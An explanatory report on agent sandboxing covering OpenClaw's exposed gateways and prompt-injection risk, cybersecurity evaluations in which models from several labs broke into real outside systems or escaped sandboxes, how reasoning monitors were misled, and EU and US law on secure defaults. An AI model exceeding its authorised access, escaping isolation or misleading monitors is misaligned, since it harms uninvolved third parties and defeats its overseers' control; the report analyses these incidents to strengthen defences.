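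OpenClaw expects each gateway to have one trusted owner. Its security policy says that the control panel is for local use only and that reports about public exposure or prompt injection are out of scope. But the project doesn't enforce local use. Another copy of the policy says that, to stay flexible, OpenClaw "does not hard-forbid non-local setups".

An agent can be unsafe even when its owner is trusted, because an assistant that reads email also reads text from strangers. The *Security* page nevertheless tells owners, "Run on those defaults and you are in good shape", which is less accurate than Steinberger's warning to non-technical users. The advice is reasonable for the network setting on an ordinary computer, but poor for someone who connects a mailbox and leaves the sandbox off, because a single malicious email could lead the agent to run commands with the owner's full permissions.

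### Harm so far

The clearest demonstration that exposure mattered came from a researcher who found the control panels in January. The researcher read the passwords for connected services from OpenClaw's configuration file, then got the agent to run commands as root inside its container by typing instructions into the chat window.

Reports of actual attacks are less detailed:

| Reported harm | Reported by | Weakness of the evidence |
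| :- | :- | :- |
| Attackers stole credentials and triggered unauthorised actions | Intruder, a security company | No number of victims |
| A criminal offered access to a chief executive's computer, including conversations with OpenClaw and a company database | Cato Networks, a security company | The description comes from the seller |
| 14 fake add-ons posing as cryptocurrency tools infected computers | OpenSourceMalware | They needed no exposed control panel |
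| An agent sent Discord and Instagram messages without permission | One user | No sign of an attacker |

TechIntelPro reports Intruder's findings, Claw Times reports the offer of access, and Fortune reports the fake add-ons. The account of unwanted messages comes from *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026), a study of users' security complaints. It classified 35.3% of the weaknesses in those complaints as failures of access control, such as exposed gateways and agents exceeding their permissions. The figure covers only weaknesses that users complained about, so it doesn't measure how often such failures happen. The OECD's *Tens of Thousands of OpenClaw AI Systems Exposed to Security Breaches* (2026) mentions data breaches and takeovers in several countries, but its summary is AI-generated from news coverage.

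SecurityScorecard also linked 549 exposed instances, or 1.4%, to earlier breach activity. SiliconANGLE took this as a sign that some of these systems had already been compromised. That may be true, but the earlier breaches could have been unrelated to OpenClaw, particularly on rented servers that pass from one customer to another.

Attackers were looking for OpenClaw gateways. Cruz quotes researchers who set up a decoy gateway and saw the first probes within minutes. Some visitors skipped the chat window and tried to run commands directly through the gateway. On 31 March, CyberDesserts found 9,993 addresses scanning OpenClaw's usual port, of which the monitoring company GreyNoise classified 3,282 as malicious. Other programs also use that port, so not all of the scans were aimed at OpenClaw.

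Much of the alarm was about what might happen. In February a SecurityScorecard executive expected criminals to assemble exposed copies of OpenClaw into a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, but didn't describe an existing one. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counts 470 security advisories between 31 January and 15 April. The advisories record reported flaws, some from a coordinated audit, rather than attacks.

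One of the flaws made the argument about network settings less important because, according to MITRE, it affected even gateways that listened only locally. If an owner opened a malicious web page, the page could use the owner's browser to give an attacker control of the gateway within milliseconds. The attacker could then change OpenClaw's settings, turn off confirmations and leave the sandbox. The project fixed the flaw in version 2026.1.29. Until then, scans of the public internet missed vulnerable gateways that listened only locally.

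### Defaults that changed during 2026

The project tightened several defaults in quick succession. OpenClaw's *clawdbot 2026.1.8* release stopped the agent from acting on direct messages from strangers. On 26 January the developers strengthened the rule that a gateway needs a password or token to listen beyond the local machine. The first release under the OpenClaw name removed the option to run without authentication. At the end of March, a test version began blocking add-ons that its scanner flags as dangerous and stopped trusting certain connections just because they came from the same machine.

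OpenClaw now generates a token during setup and rejects connections through a reverse proxy that the owner hasn't configured it to trust. It won't start with a blank token or a known example token from a published guide. It apparently still accepts short tokens, since the documentation mentions only that a separate security audit warns about tokens under 24 characters.

The `openclaw security audit` command looks for risky settings and can correct some of them. It helps owners who know about it and run it. The stricter defaults help everyone who installs a current version, but not people who never update.

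The project made it harder for strangers to reach the agent, but the sandbox stayed off throughout, which left it to the owner to decide what the agent can access.

### NVIDIA's isolated versions

At its GTC conference in 2026, NVIDIA announced NemoClaw, a security layer that companies can put around OpenClaw. NVIDIA also makes OpenShell, a program that isolates several kinds of agents. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) explains how OpenShell works. The agent runs in a sandbox whose only network connection leads to a supervisor, a separate program that checks each request against the owner's rules. If the rules allow the request, the supervisor adds any password it needs and makes the connection itself, so the agent can use a service without holding the password. Linux's own access controls limit which files the agent can open.

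An owner can combine OpenClaw and OpenShell in two ways. The first is to run all of OpenClaw inside OpenShell, which confines the gateway as well as the tools. The second is to use a plugin that makes OpenShell the sandbox for OpenClaw's tools only, which leaves the gateway and its passwords outside. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the gateway doesn't need to be confined, but an owner might still want to confine it because of the flaw with the malicious web page.

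Abdollahi and colleagues consider even OpenShell's usual arrangement too weak against a capable agent, because an agent that escapes its sandbox might take over the supervisor. Their prototype runs the supervisor in its own virtual machine, which the processor protects, but this reduces network speed by half or more.

The more immediate limitation for ordinary owners is that they have to find and install OpenShell. It could protect many people if companies or hosting services set it up for them, but there are no figures on how many companies or services have done so.

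### What later scans can show

CyberDesserts concluded that exposure fell by about 53% between February and the end of March, and credited patching, safer settings and security warnings. But it compared counts from two different sources, 135,000 from SecurityScorecard and 63,070 from Censys. Censys's own count rose nearly threefold, from 21,639 in January to 63,070 in March. Those two figures are not directly comparable either, because the January search looked for page titles and the March search identified the software on four ports.

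On 11 March China's government barred state enterprises and government agencies from installing OpenClaw on office devices, which gave some owners another reason to stop. About half of the instances in the March search were on the Chinese cloud services of Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. CyberDesserts points out that most of these are developers' and start-ups' servers, which the restriction didn't cover.

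Even a real fall in exposure would be little evidence of better isolation, because closing the port doesn't change the agent's access to files and passwords. Thousands of the machines in the March search also ran database software, so a hijacked agent on one of them might have been able to reach a database as well as its owner's mailbox.

A scan that recorded both versions and responses, as Rapid7's scan of Redis did, would be a better test. It would show how many people running current versions still leave the control panel open, though not how many have turned on the sandbox.

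## AI companies' own test environments

Many OpenClaw owners had no security training, so their mistakes may be a poor guide to how specialists behave. AI companies' own security tests are a good check on whether people who understand the risk will set up opt-in isolation properly, because both the companies and the contractors they hire are experts.

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google disclosed that models under test had broken into real outside systems. Most of the tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Companies use these exercises to find out how dangerous a model is before they release it. They therefore switch off some of the safeguards that normally stop it from hacking and rely on isolation to protect everyone outside the test.

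### An open connection at a contractor

All four companies had incidents in test environments built by Irregular, a security company that evaluates models for AI developers. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three that Anthropic found. The machines should have had no internet access, and Claude was told in its prompt that they had none. Because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with Irregular, the machines were connected without either company knowing.

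In four runs of one exercise, Claude attacked a real company whose web address matched the fictional target's name, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another exercise, it published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. In a third exercise, it failed to reach its simulated target, scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into an unrelated company's application.

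Anthropic started looking for such cases on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a more serious incident of its own. By the next day it had found all three, the earliest of them from April. Neither of the two victims Anthropic could reach had noticed the intrusion. In August, while gathering transcripts for an outside investigation, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

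Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that OpenAI's models had also reached the internet and exploited a real website that shared the fictional target's name, according to OpenAI (2026). ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026) reports that Meta blamed a similar break-in on a "misconfiguration" in Irregular's testing. In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Irregular confirmed the cause was the same. Google said the intrusions did no damage, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026).

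| Case | Intended isolation | What went wrong | Who built the environment | How long it went unnoticed |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Anthropic, four incidents | No internet access | The connection was open | Irregular | About seven months for the January incident, three for the one in April |
| OpenAI, Irregular's tests | No internet access | The connection was open | Irregular | Not published |
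| Meta | No internet access | The connection was open | Irregular | Not published |
| Google | No internet access | The connection was open | Irregular | About two months |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | No direct internet access | The models defeated the isolation | OpenAI | Nearly eight weeks before OpenAI understood it |

The mistakes in the first four rows share a cause, because one contractor's environment brought the same fault into all four companies' tests. An unsafe container image similarly passes its settings to everyone who downloads it.

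### Isolation that the models defeated

OpenAI itself built the test environment from which models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) says that the sandboxes had no direct internet access and could install software packages only through an internal service. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company had tested and validated the sandbox. The models got out by exploiting previously unknown software flaws.

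Careful configuration alone would not have prevented this, but OpenAI could have stopped it sooner. In late May, one of its teams saw models using the internet without permission. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI's security staff removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the affected service, but the people leading the response did not realise how far the models had got. Evaluations resumed, and by 8 July the models were back on the internet. On 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack, OpenAI received an alert that led it to discover the full extent of what had happened.

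OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but was not running them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. OpenAI now requires such monitoring for its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or evaluations. When an alert is among the most severe, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also separating its sandboxes more strongly, so that compromising one component should not be enough to reach the internet.

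The UK's AI Security Institute, by contrast, had deliberately given agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic then took actions on the live internet that the institute had not authorised. The only restriction was a prompt that listed which systems were in scope but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. The institute was monitoring network traffic, and according to OpenAI, it noticed unusual data transfers three days after the evaluation began, then contained the activity within about an hour.

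### How specialists missed it

Anthropic and Irregular knew the risk, and at least Anthropic had decided on isolation. They had the technical knowledge to configure it but failed to do so. A person familiar with the matter told Sabin that the AI companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, and that these tests typically had internet access. An engineer at Irregular could therefore have seen an open connection as normal while one at Anthropic assumed it was closed.

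The working conditions made such a mixup more likely. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes running thousands of simulations per evaluation, usually within 48 to 72 hours, with settings that vary by experiment. Some tests need internet access to be realistic, so a setting that is right for one test can be wrong for another.

Irregular's account focuses on the fictional company name. Irregular normally checks that an invented name doesn't belong to a real company, and this time the check missed a little-known website. But a better name would not have prevented Claude's malicious package or its attack on an unrelated company. Irregular also traces the problem to a single evaluation scenario, whereas Anthropic describes a different scenario for each of its first three incidents, all of which involved the open connection.

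Outside experts found Irregular's account hard to assess. It doesn't give the total number of incidents. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objects that the account gives three incompatible explanations for the name match: an oversight, an obscure website, and a website registered after the test was designed. Each would call for a different remedy. One of Irregular's proposals, rechecking names before every run, mainly helps with websites registered after a test is designed.

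Anthropic's own safeguards also had gaps. In April, the company had begun a company-wide security effort that eventually involved about 150 product engineers and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that this work missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties, and that the company had largely relied on the configuration of the environment as its only layer of defence. Anthropic then reviewed its own recent evaluations and found several misconfigured sandboxes that models had made use of, though none led to a break-in elsewhere.

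Other specialists have made configuration mistakes. METR (2026), the independent evaluator that Anthropic asked to investigate its incidents, disclosed that it had accidentally left one of its own systems reachable from the internet, and that an attacker had tried and failed to get internal data. Pentera's *When the Lab Door Stays Open* (2026) reports that leading security vendors had exposed deliberately vulnerable training applications. Those vendors almost certainly knew the danger. Pentera sells security testing, so it has an interest in finding such mistakes.

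### Why there is no failure rate

Incident rates are a poor measure of how often the isolation was missing, because they count only break-ins. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs, of which six led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. Irregular puts incidents at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. A run with an open connection doesn't count if the model stayed inside the simulation, as Irregular says the vast majority did.

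The number of open connections behind six break-ins could be small or large. Suppose a model with an open connection attacks a real system one time in ten. Then six break-ins would imply about 60 open runs. If it does so one time in 1,000 (both rates are invented), they would imply

6 ÷ 0.001 = 6,000

or about 4% of the runs reviewed. Anthropic chose the 141,006 runs because Claude could have obtained internet access in them. It has not published how many should have been isolated, or how many of those actually were. The January incident was not among them at all.

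For the same reason, a clean record is weak evidence of good isolation. METR reported in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no sign of agents hacking third parties. This result is reassuring about harm, but a scan for break-ins can miss an open boundary that no model happened to cross.

The incidents also don't show that experts are as careless as everyone else, since nobody has measured ordinary users on the same task. Specialists may well configure isolation correctly far more often. They also use it under harsher conditions, because their models are instructed to attack something and, in Anthropic's incidents, worked for 10 to 34 hours per run. A coding agent fixing a bug has much less reason to look for a way out. A developer who makes the same mistake may never find out, because nothing happens until a prompt injection or a malicious package uses the open connection.

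### Checking that the boundary holds

A simple connection test should have caught the fault at Irregular. Before a run, a small program on every machine the agent can use tries to reach a server on the public internet, by both name and numeric address. It should try both because blocking name lookups can make a connection look closed while numeric addresses still work. Every attempt should fail. The program should then contact a service the agent does need, normally the one that runs the model, to confirm that the test itself is working.

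Anthropic says measures such as checking every path to the internet beforehand could have prevented its incidents or made them less likely. It now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify the configuration before each evaluation. Repeating the check matters because settings change between experiments, so an earlier pass is weak evidence that the current run is isolated.

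Checking network logs during the run could have caught whatever the connection test missed. If a test should have no internet access, any connection to a public address other than the model's own service is a fault, and a simple rule could have stopped the run at the first one. Irregular argues that monitoring these evaluations is difficult because their logs are full of hacking that the model is supposed to do, and incidents tend to come late, after hundreds of steps. That is a real problem for a monitor that has to separate permitted attacks from forbidden ones, but this rule doesn't need to make that distinction.

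Monitors that rely on the model's reasoning are easier to mislead. Anthropic tested several kinds of monitor on its incidents. Its new live monitors, which block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour. A monitor that reviews reasoning afterwards would have missed the malicious package, because Claude's repeated statements that the environment was simulated misled the monitor as well.

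The prompts made the problem worse by telling Claude that it had no internet access, which gave it a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic now recommends instructing the model ("You should not access the internet") rather than telling it that it has no access. It is uncertain how much this would have helped. In July, Anthropic largely accepted that Claude had been misled, but by September it had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards carrying on. Clearer prompts are useful but can't replace blocking internet access, because when researchers replayed parts of the package incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

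None of the simple checks would have been enough in the Hugging Face case, where the sandbox had no direct connection to find. For that kind of failure, Anthropic asks evaluators to have the model under test try to escape first, under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. It recommends doing this at length, and the arithmetic supports that advice. If *n* independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 1,000 failed attempts, that leaves room for

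3 ÷ 1,000 × 10,000 = 30

escapes in 10,000 real runs. Even that assumes the model tries as hard in the rehearsal as it does in the evaluation.

Most people running a coding agent don't need such a rehearsal, but they could use the connection test. A developer can run it inside a container with a command or two, and an agent framework could run it automatically at the start of each session and refuse to continue if a supposedly blocked connection worked. OpenClaw already refuses to run a sandboxed command when no sandbox is available, but that check doesn't confirm that the sandbox blocks what the user thinks it does.

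## Laws that require safe default settings

Developers still mostly decide whether their agents have a sandbox and whether the agents check it. Governments have taken similar choices away from the makers of some other products, starting with factory passwords. The European Union has since adopted a general requirement for secure defaults, which will cover many coding agents from December 2027.

### Default passwords and the FTC

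Makers of routers and cameras often gave every unit the same password and left the buyer to change it. California's connected-device law, in force since January 2020, requires reasonable security features. If people can log in to a device from outside its local network, the law accepts either a different password for each unit or a setup step that makes the owner create new login details before first use. The UK has required unique or user-chosen passwords on consumer devices since 29 April 2024, with fines of up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

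Neither law is likely to cover coding agents, because both regulate devices. California's law also does not make device makers responsible for unrelated software that users install, and the UK exempts most laptops and desktop computers. A narrow rule is easy to check, though, because an inspector can unpack two devices and compare their passwords. There is little public evidence on whether either law reduced break-ins. Any effect would take time to appear, since old devices with shared passwords can stay online for years, as old MongoDB installations did.

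The US has no general federal law on default settings. Instead, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has brought cases against individual companies for unfair or deceptive practices. The case most similar to running an AI agent without a sandbox is its 2016 case against the router maker ASUS. ASUS let owners plug a storage drive into the router and reach it over the internet. According to the FTC, the default setting gave anyone on the internet access to the drive, ASUS didn't explain this to owners, and attackers got into more than 12,900 drives. ASUS settled and agreed to independent security audits for 20 years.

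The other two cases were more about companies' claims that their products were secure. TRENDnet sold cameras as secure, but a software fault made feeds public even when the owner had required a login, and hackers posted links to nearly 700 feeds. The FTC sued D-Link in 2017 over its claims that its routers and cameras were secure, alleging faults such as login details built into the camera software. A judge dismissed the unfairness claim because the FTC had not identified actual harm to consumers, but part of the deception case continued. D-Link settled in 2019 and agreed to run a security programme.

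These cases would be hard to repeat against a developer like Pi's, who doesn't deceive users because the lack of a sandbox is plainly disclosed. The FTC could instead claim unfairness, but it would have to show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided. The developer could reply that users could have run the agent in a container. The FTC would then need evidence of how many users can do that and how many do.

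In May 2024 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, also launched a voluntary pledge, Secure by Design, with 68 software companies. The companies promised measurable progress within a year on seven goals, with no penalties for falling short. One goal was to reduce default passwords, but none concerned isolation. Two officials who had led the Secure by Design work, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, left the agency in April 2025.

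### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) applies to hardware and software that connects to a device or network. Annex I, its list of security requirements, requires manufacturers to supply products "with a secure by default configuration". Users must also be able to reset a product to its original state. For a coding agent, that could mean a command that clears every allow rule the user has saved, which would help people who no longer remember what they approved.

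The Act contains 51 definitions, but none of "secure by default". Manufacturers must determine what it means for their product through a written risk assessment, which must consider both the intended use and how people can be expected to use the product. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the European Commission's official guidance, explains that manufacturers can't base this decision on their own risk tolerance, commercial strategy or costs. If the available measures can't adequately address a risk, manufacturers may have to change the product's design or intended purpose.

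Other requirements in Annex I are relevant to isolation. Products must limit their attack surface (the points where an attacker could get in) and reduce the impact of an incident. The second requirement comes close to describing a sandbox, but Annex I never mentions sandboxes. All of these requirements apply only "where applicable", based on the risk assessment.

The Act requires automatic security updates to be on by default where applicable, with an easy way to turn them off. A sandbox that is on by default but that users can disable would fit the same pattern.

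### Which agents it covers

The Act covers software that people install and run themselves, and any remote service from the same manufacturer that the software needs to function. Software that people use only remotely normally falls outside it, according to Orrick. Claude Code on a laptop would therefore be covered, and the model service behind it probably would be too, but the version that runs on Anthropic's servers probably would not. The duty therefore applies roughly where it is needed, because users of the hosted version don't have to set up isolation themselves.

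Open-source agents are harder to place. The European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) works through several examples in its March draft. A free open-source VPN app is covered if users can pay for extra servers through it, because the publisher is using the app to sell something else. A free command-line tool is not covered merely because its publisher also offers optional training and advice. Applied to agents, these examples suggest the following:

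| How the agent reaches users | Likely position of the supplier | Must the default be secure? |
| :- | :- | :- |
| A company charges for an agent that users install | Manufacturer | Yes |
| A company gives away an open-source agent and sells model access through it | Manufacturer | Yes |
| A company or foundation gives sustained support to a free open-source agent meant for commercial use, and earns nothing from it | Open-source steward | No |
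| An individual gives away an open-source agent and earns nothing from it | Outside the Act | No |
| A company runs the agent on its own servers | Normally outside the Act | No |

An open-source steward is an organisation that keeps such a project going without being its manufacturer. Stewards must have a security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report some vulnerabilities and incidents. They don't have to meet Annex I, and authorities can't fine them.

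The exemption protects volunteers from obligations they could not afford to meet, but it could also cover Pi or OpenClaw, which both leave isolation off by default. Whether it does depends on who publishes the agent and whether they make money from it. A company that builds a free agent into its own commercial product would have to make the whole product comply, including the parts it didn't write. The Act could therefore lead a business selling a ready-made version of OpenClaw to turn the sandbox on, while someone who downloads OpenClaw from the project itself would still get it with the sandbox off.

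### Dates and enforcement

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. They must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and more detail within 72 hours. The duty also covers products that went on sale before that date. If criminals exploited a weakness in an agent to run commands on users' computers, the agent's manufacturer would probably have to report it. The manufacturer would not have to report a researcher's harmless demonstration.

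The secure-default requirement applies from 11 December 2027. The Commission adopted its non-binding guidance on 27 July 2026. The guidance changed no obligation or date, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026).

Products already on the market by that date are exempt until the manufacturer substantially modifies them. Under the Commission's draft, every copy of a software version counts as placed on the market when the manufacturer first offers that version, even if someone downloads it years later. A product that receives only minor updates keeps its original date. Coding agents change quickly, and an update that adds new functions and increases the risk would normally count as a substantial modification. Even then, Orrick reports, the manufacturer doesn't have to make the whole product comply. An agent launched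 in 2026 might therefore keep an old default for some time, much as Amazon's older servers kept the original metadata service.

Breaking the Annex I requirements can cost up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is the higher of the two for companies with a turnover above

€15 million ÷ 0.025 = €600 million

Most manufacturers will certify their own products, according to the law firm CMS. Makers of coding agents could probably do so too, because coding agents aren't on the Act's list of important products, which face stricter checks. The list does include "hypervisors and container runtime systems", the software that runs virtual machines and containers, in the class that needs outside assessment. A company selling a virtual machine to confine agents could therefore face a stricter procedure than the company selling the unconfined agent.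 But an agent doesn't move into the stricter class just because it includes such a component, so the rule gives developers no reason to leave one out.

Manufacturers also lack technical standards that would turn the general wording into specific tests. cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back* (2026) calls these standards the most important missing piece, and reports that the Commission proposed in July to give the drafters two more months. Until the standards exist, each manufacturer has to decide what a secure default is without knowing whether the authorities will agree.

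### Would an optional sandbox comply?

Suppose a company sells a subscription to a coding agent that people install on their own computers. The agent runs commands with the user's permissions. A second model screens its actions, and a sandbox is available but off by default. Claude Code worked much like this in late 2026. If the company first offered the agent in 2028, the Act would apply in full, and the company would have to justify leaving the sandbox off by default.

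The company could argue that "secure" doesn't mean "as secure as possible", since otherwise every product with an optional extra protection would break the law. The Act requires a level of security appropriate to the risks and leaves the choice of technology open, so a good reviewing model might be enough. The company could point to Anthropic's experiment, in which such a model caught many more dangerous commands than people did. The legislators also specified that automatic updates should be on by default, and they could have done the same for isolation if they had wanted it everywhere.

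The company could add that a sandbox conflicts with the product's purpose, since some tools a coding agent needs fail inside one. The Act lets a manufacturer set aside a requirement that is incompatible with the nature of a product if it justifies this in writing. If a risk remains, the manufacturer must address it in another way, and the examples given include limiting the product to trusted environments and informing users about the risk. On this reading, a clear instruction to run the agent in a container might be enough.

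An authority would have good replies to both arguments. Codex ships with its sandbox on, so a coding agent can evidently work inside one. If a sandbox breaks some tools, that is a reason to let users make exceptions, which the Act allows. The reviewing model reduces the number of dangerous commands but does not limit the damage from those it misses, whereas Annex I calls for measures that reduce the impact of an incident.

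Relying on instructions is even weaker, because the risk assessment has to cover foreseeable use. A company that knows of results like Prasakis's survey, in which about half of respondents had never used a sandbox, can hardly call unconfined use unforeseeable. If it claimed that most customers isolate the agent themselves, an authority could ask for supporting figures. That might reveal how many customers do so, which Anthropic's published data doesn't show, although the Act doesn't require the company to make the number public.

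The exception for tailor-made products covers only a product fitted to a particular purpose for a particular business user, where both sides have explicitly agreed to different terms. A bank that commissions its own agent and already runs everything in virtual machines could agree to receive the agent without a sandbox. A standard subscription doesn't qualify just because the customer is a business or has clicked to accept the terms, and consumers can't use the exception.

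According to Orrick, the guidance treats variants with different components, configurations or enabled functions as distinct products. If the Mac and Windows versions differ in this way, the company would have to justify separately why it leaves the sandbox off on a Mac, where it works without extra setup. That could weaken the argument that the sandbox is off everywhere because it doesn't work on Windows and the company wants the same default on every system.

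An authority probably has the better case against an agent that can run any command with no sandbox, prompts or reviewer. If a capable reviewer is on by default, the outcome is much less certain and could depend on what the technical standards eventually require. The authority's case would be strongest where the sandbox already works, the manufacturer recommends it, and turning it on would break little of what most users do.

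### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act divides duties between providers, which develop an AI system and supply it under their own name, and deployers, which use one in their work. Someone who uses an agent only for personal purposes is not a deployer. The division seems relevant to isolation because deployers of high-risk systems must follow the provider's instructions for use. If those instructions required a container, a business that ran the system without one would breach its own duty.

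Most coding agents, however, are not high-risk systems. The category covers specific uses, such as selecting job applicants, and safety components of certain regulated products. A company that used a general agent to rank applicants could bring it into the category, and might then take on the provider's duties itself. The provider of a high-risk system has to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible before relying on instructions to address the rest, so it would be difficult to justify leaving a workable sandbox off by default and telling deployers to turn it on.

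White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amendment in July 2026 postponed most of these duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems. Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* gives the date as 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products as a safety component. Once the duties apply, a high-risk system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements, and has documentation showing this, will also count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement.

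The AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose models require makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, but they don't specify how an agent built on such a model should be configured. No provision of the AI Act directly requires an ordinary coding agent to start in a sandbox, so the Cyber Resilience Act is more relevant for now.

### Rules about what users see

A regulator could also require agents to show whether they are confined. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, examined 22 agent systems and identified six interface features that laws could require, including a way to interrupt the agent and a display of its plans and actions. For agents with low-level control of a computer, such as access to its command line, they propose that the interface show that the agent is in a sandbox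 and report on the sandbox's "health", for example its age and any sign of leaked activity.

Many of the systems already showed that a sandbox was in use, but few reported its health. Feng and colleagues would regulate health reporting first, because developers have little commercial reason to add it on their own. They compare this to existing interface rules, such as the legal requirement for an unsubscribe button in marketing emails.

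The proposal would help most where protection fails without the user noticing, as can happen when Claude Code's sandbox doesn't start. It would help much less where the user never turned the sandbox on, because a small "no sandbox" label might be as easy to overlook as Chrome's "Not Secure" label. Feng and colleagues didn't test their six features on users, and they recommend doing so before any law requires them.

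They also acknowledge that a poor measure of health could convince people that a broken sandbox is working. The display would be more reliable if it were based on a connection test at the start of each session rather than on the sandbox's age. A technical standard under the Cyber Resilience Act could require products to run this test and refuse to start if it fails, which would protect users who never look at the display.

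## Who is liable when isolation was never switched on

The Cyber Resilience Act lets authorities fine a manufacturer for an unsafe default, but it doesn't compensate anyone for the damage, so the injured person usually has to sue. Suppose a user runs a coding agent without the container its guide recommends. The agent reads a web page that contains a prompt injection. It deletes files throughout the user's home folder, then breaks into a stranger's server and wipes the data there.

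The user could sue the agent's supplier over the files. The stranger could sue the supplier, the user or both. The attacker who wrote the web page is also at fault, but the victims may never find out who that was.

A developer reported something like the first half of this scenario in September 2026. Claude Code deleted 48,000 of the developer's files, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site, reports that the developer had told the agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone. The test environment contained 614 Windows folders that were really pointers to the originals, and the agent followed them while cleaning up. An automated summary of the Reddit discussion said commenters blamed the developer for ignoring basic good practice. US product liability law often assigns blame to the user less readily.

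### Unsafe designs and inadequate warnings

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law. Many state courts draw on the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of the law published in 1998 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under section 2, a design is defective if its foreseeable risks "could have been reduced or avoided by the adoption of a reasonable alternative design" and the product is not reasonably safe without that design.

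The user in the scenario would propose the same agent with a sandbox switched on, which is easier to argue because Codex already ships that way. The stranger needs an alternative that also limits network access, because the agent could still have attacked the server from a sandbox that confines only files or from a container with Docker's default network settings. The supplier could therefore argue that following the guide would not have prevented the stranger's harm. That argument might backfire, because it means the guide's advice was inadequate.

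Inadequate warnings are a separate kind of defect. The Restatement's test, as quoted on Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, is whether reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced or avoided the harm. Suppliers who plainly state that an agent has no sandbox, as Pi's developers do, have a good defense against a claim of inadequate warning. A supplier who recommended a container without mentioning that it leaves the network open would have a weaker one.

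But a good warning doesn't defeat a claim about the design. The Restatement says in a comment, "Warnings are not, however, a substitute for the provision of a reasonably safe design." It explains that users may not receive a warning, may be inattentive, or may have too little reason to comply. If a safer design is reasonable, the manufacturer should adopt it instead of relying on a warning that leaves a significant risk. A warning is normally enough only if no such design is workable. Anthropic has itself published figures on how routinely people approve permission prompts, so a supplier could hardly claim that it couldn't foresee inattention.

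The Texas Supreme Court applied this comment in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998), where the injured man, Roberto Martinez, had ignored every warning. A 16-inch tyre exploded while he was fitting it to a 16.5-inch rim. A red and yellow label on the tyre warned against doing this and showed a worker flying through the air. Martinez believed the rim was 16 inches, and his employer had provided no working mounting machine.

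The jury held the manufacturer, Goodrich, entirely responsible, and the court upheld the award for the man's injuries. Competitors already sold tyres with a stronger bead, the wire-reinforced edge that grips the rim, and Goodrich switched to it a year after making the tyre that exploded. The court still treated the warning as one factor for the jury to weigh. Goodrich also had evidence that few accidents involved tyres with this label, and the court thought this might have persuaded many juries.

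Not every state uses the Restatement's test. In a case excerpted in CALI's *Design Defects (Socratic Script)*, a Nevada court explains that the state's courts have long asked whether a product was more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. An office worker might expect an agent to leave files outside the current project alone, but someone who had read that the agent could do anything its user could do would have less reason to expect this.

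### Safety equipment left to the buyer

The closest cases to an optional sandbox involve machines sold without safety equipment. In *Bexiga v. Havir Manufacturing Corp.* (1972), decided by the Supreme Court of New Jersey, a punch press had crushed the hand of John Bexiga, an 18-year-old high school student who worked nights. He placed metal discs in the machine by hand and pressed a foot pedal to lower the ram. He had done this about 270 times in 40 minutes when he reached in to straighten a disc and pressed the pedal at the same moment.

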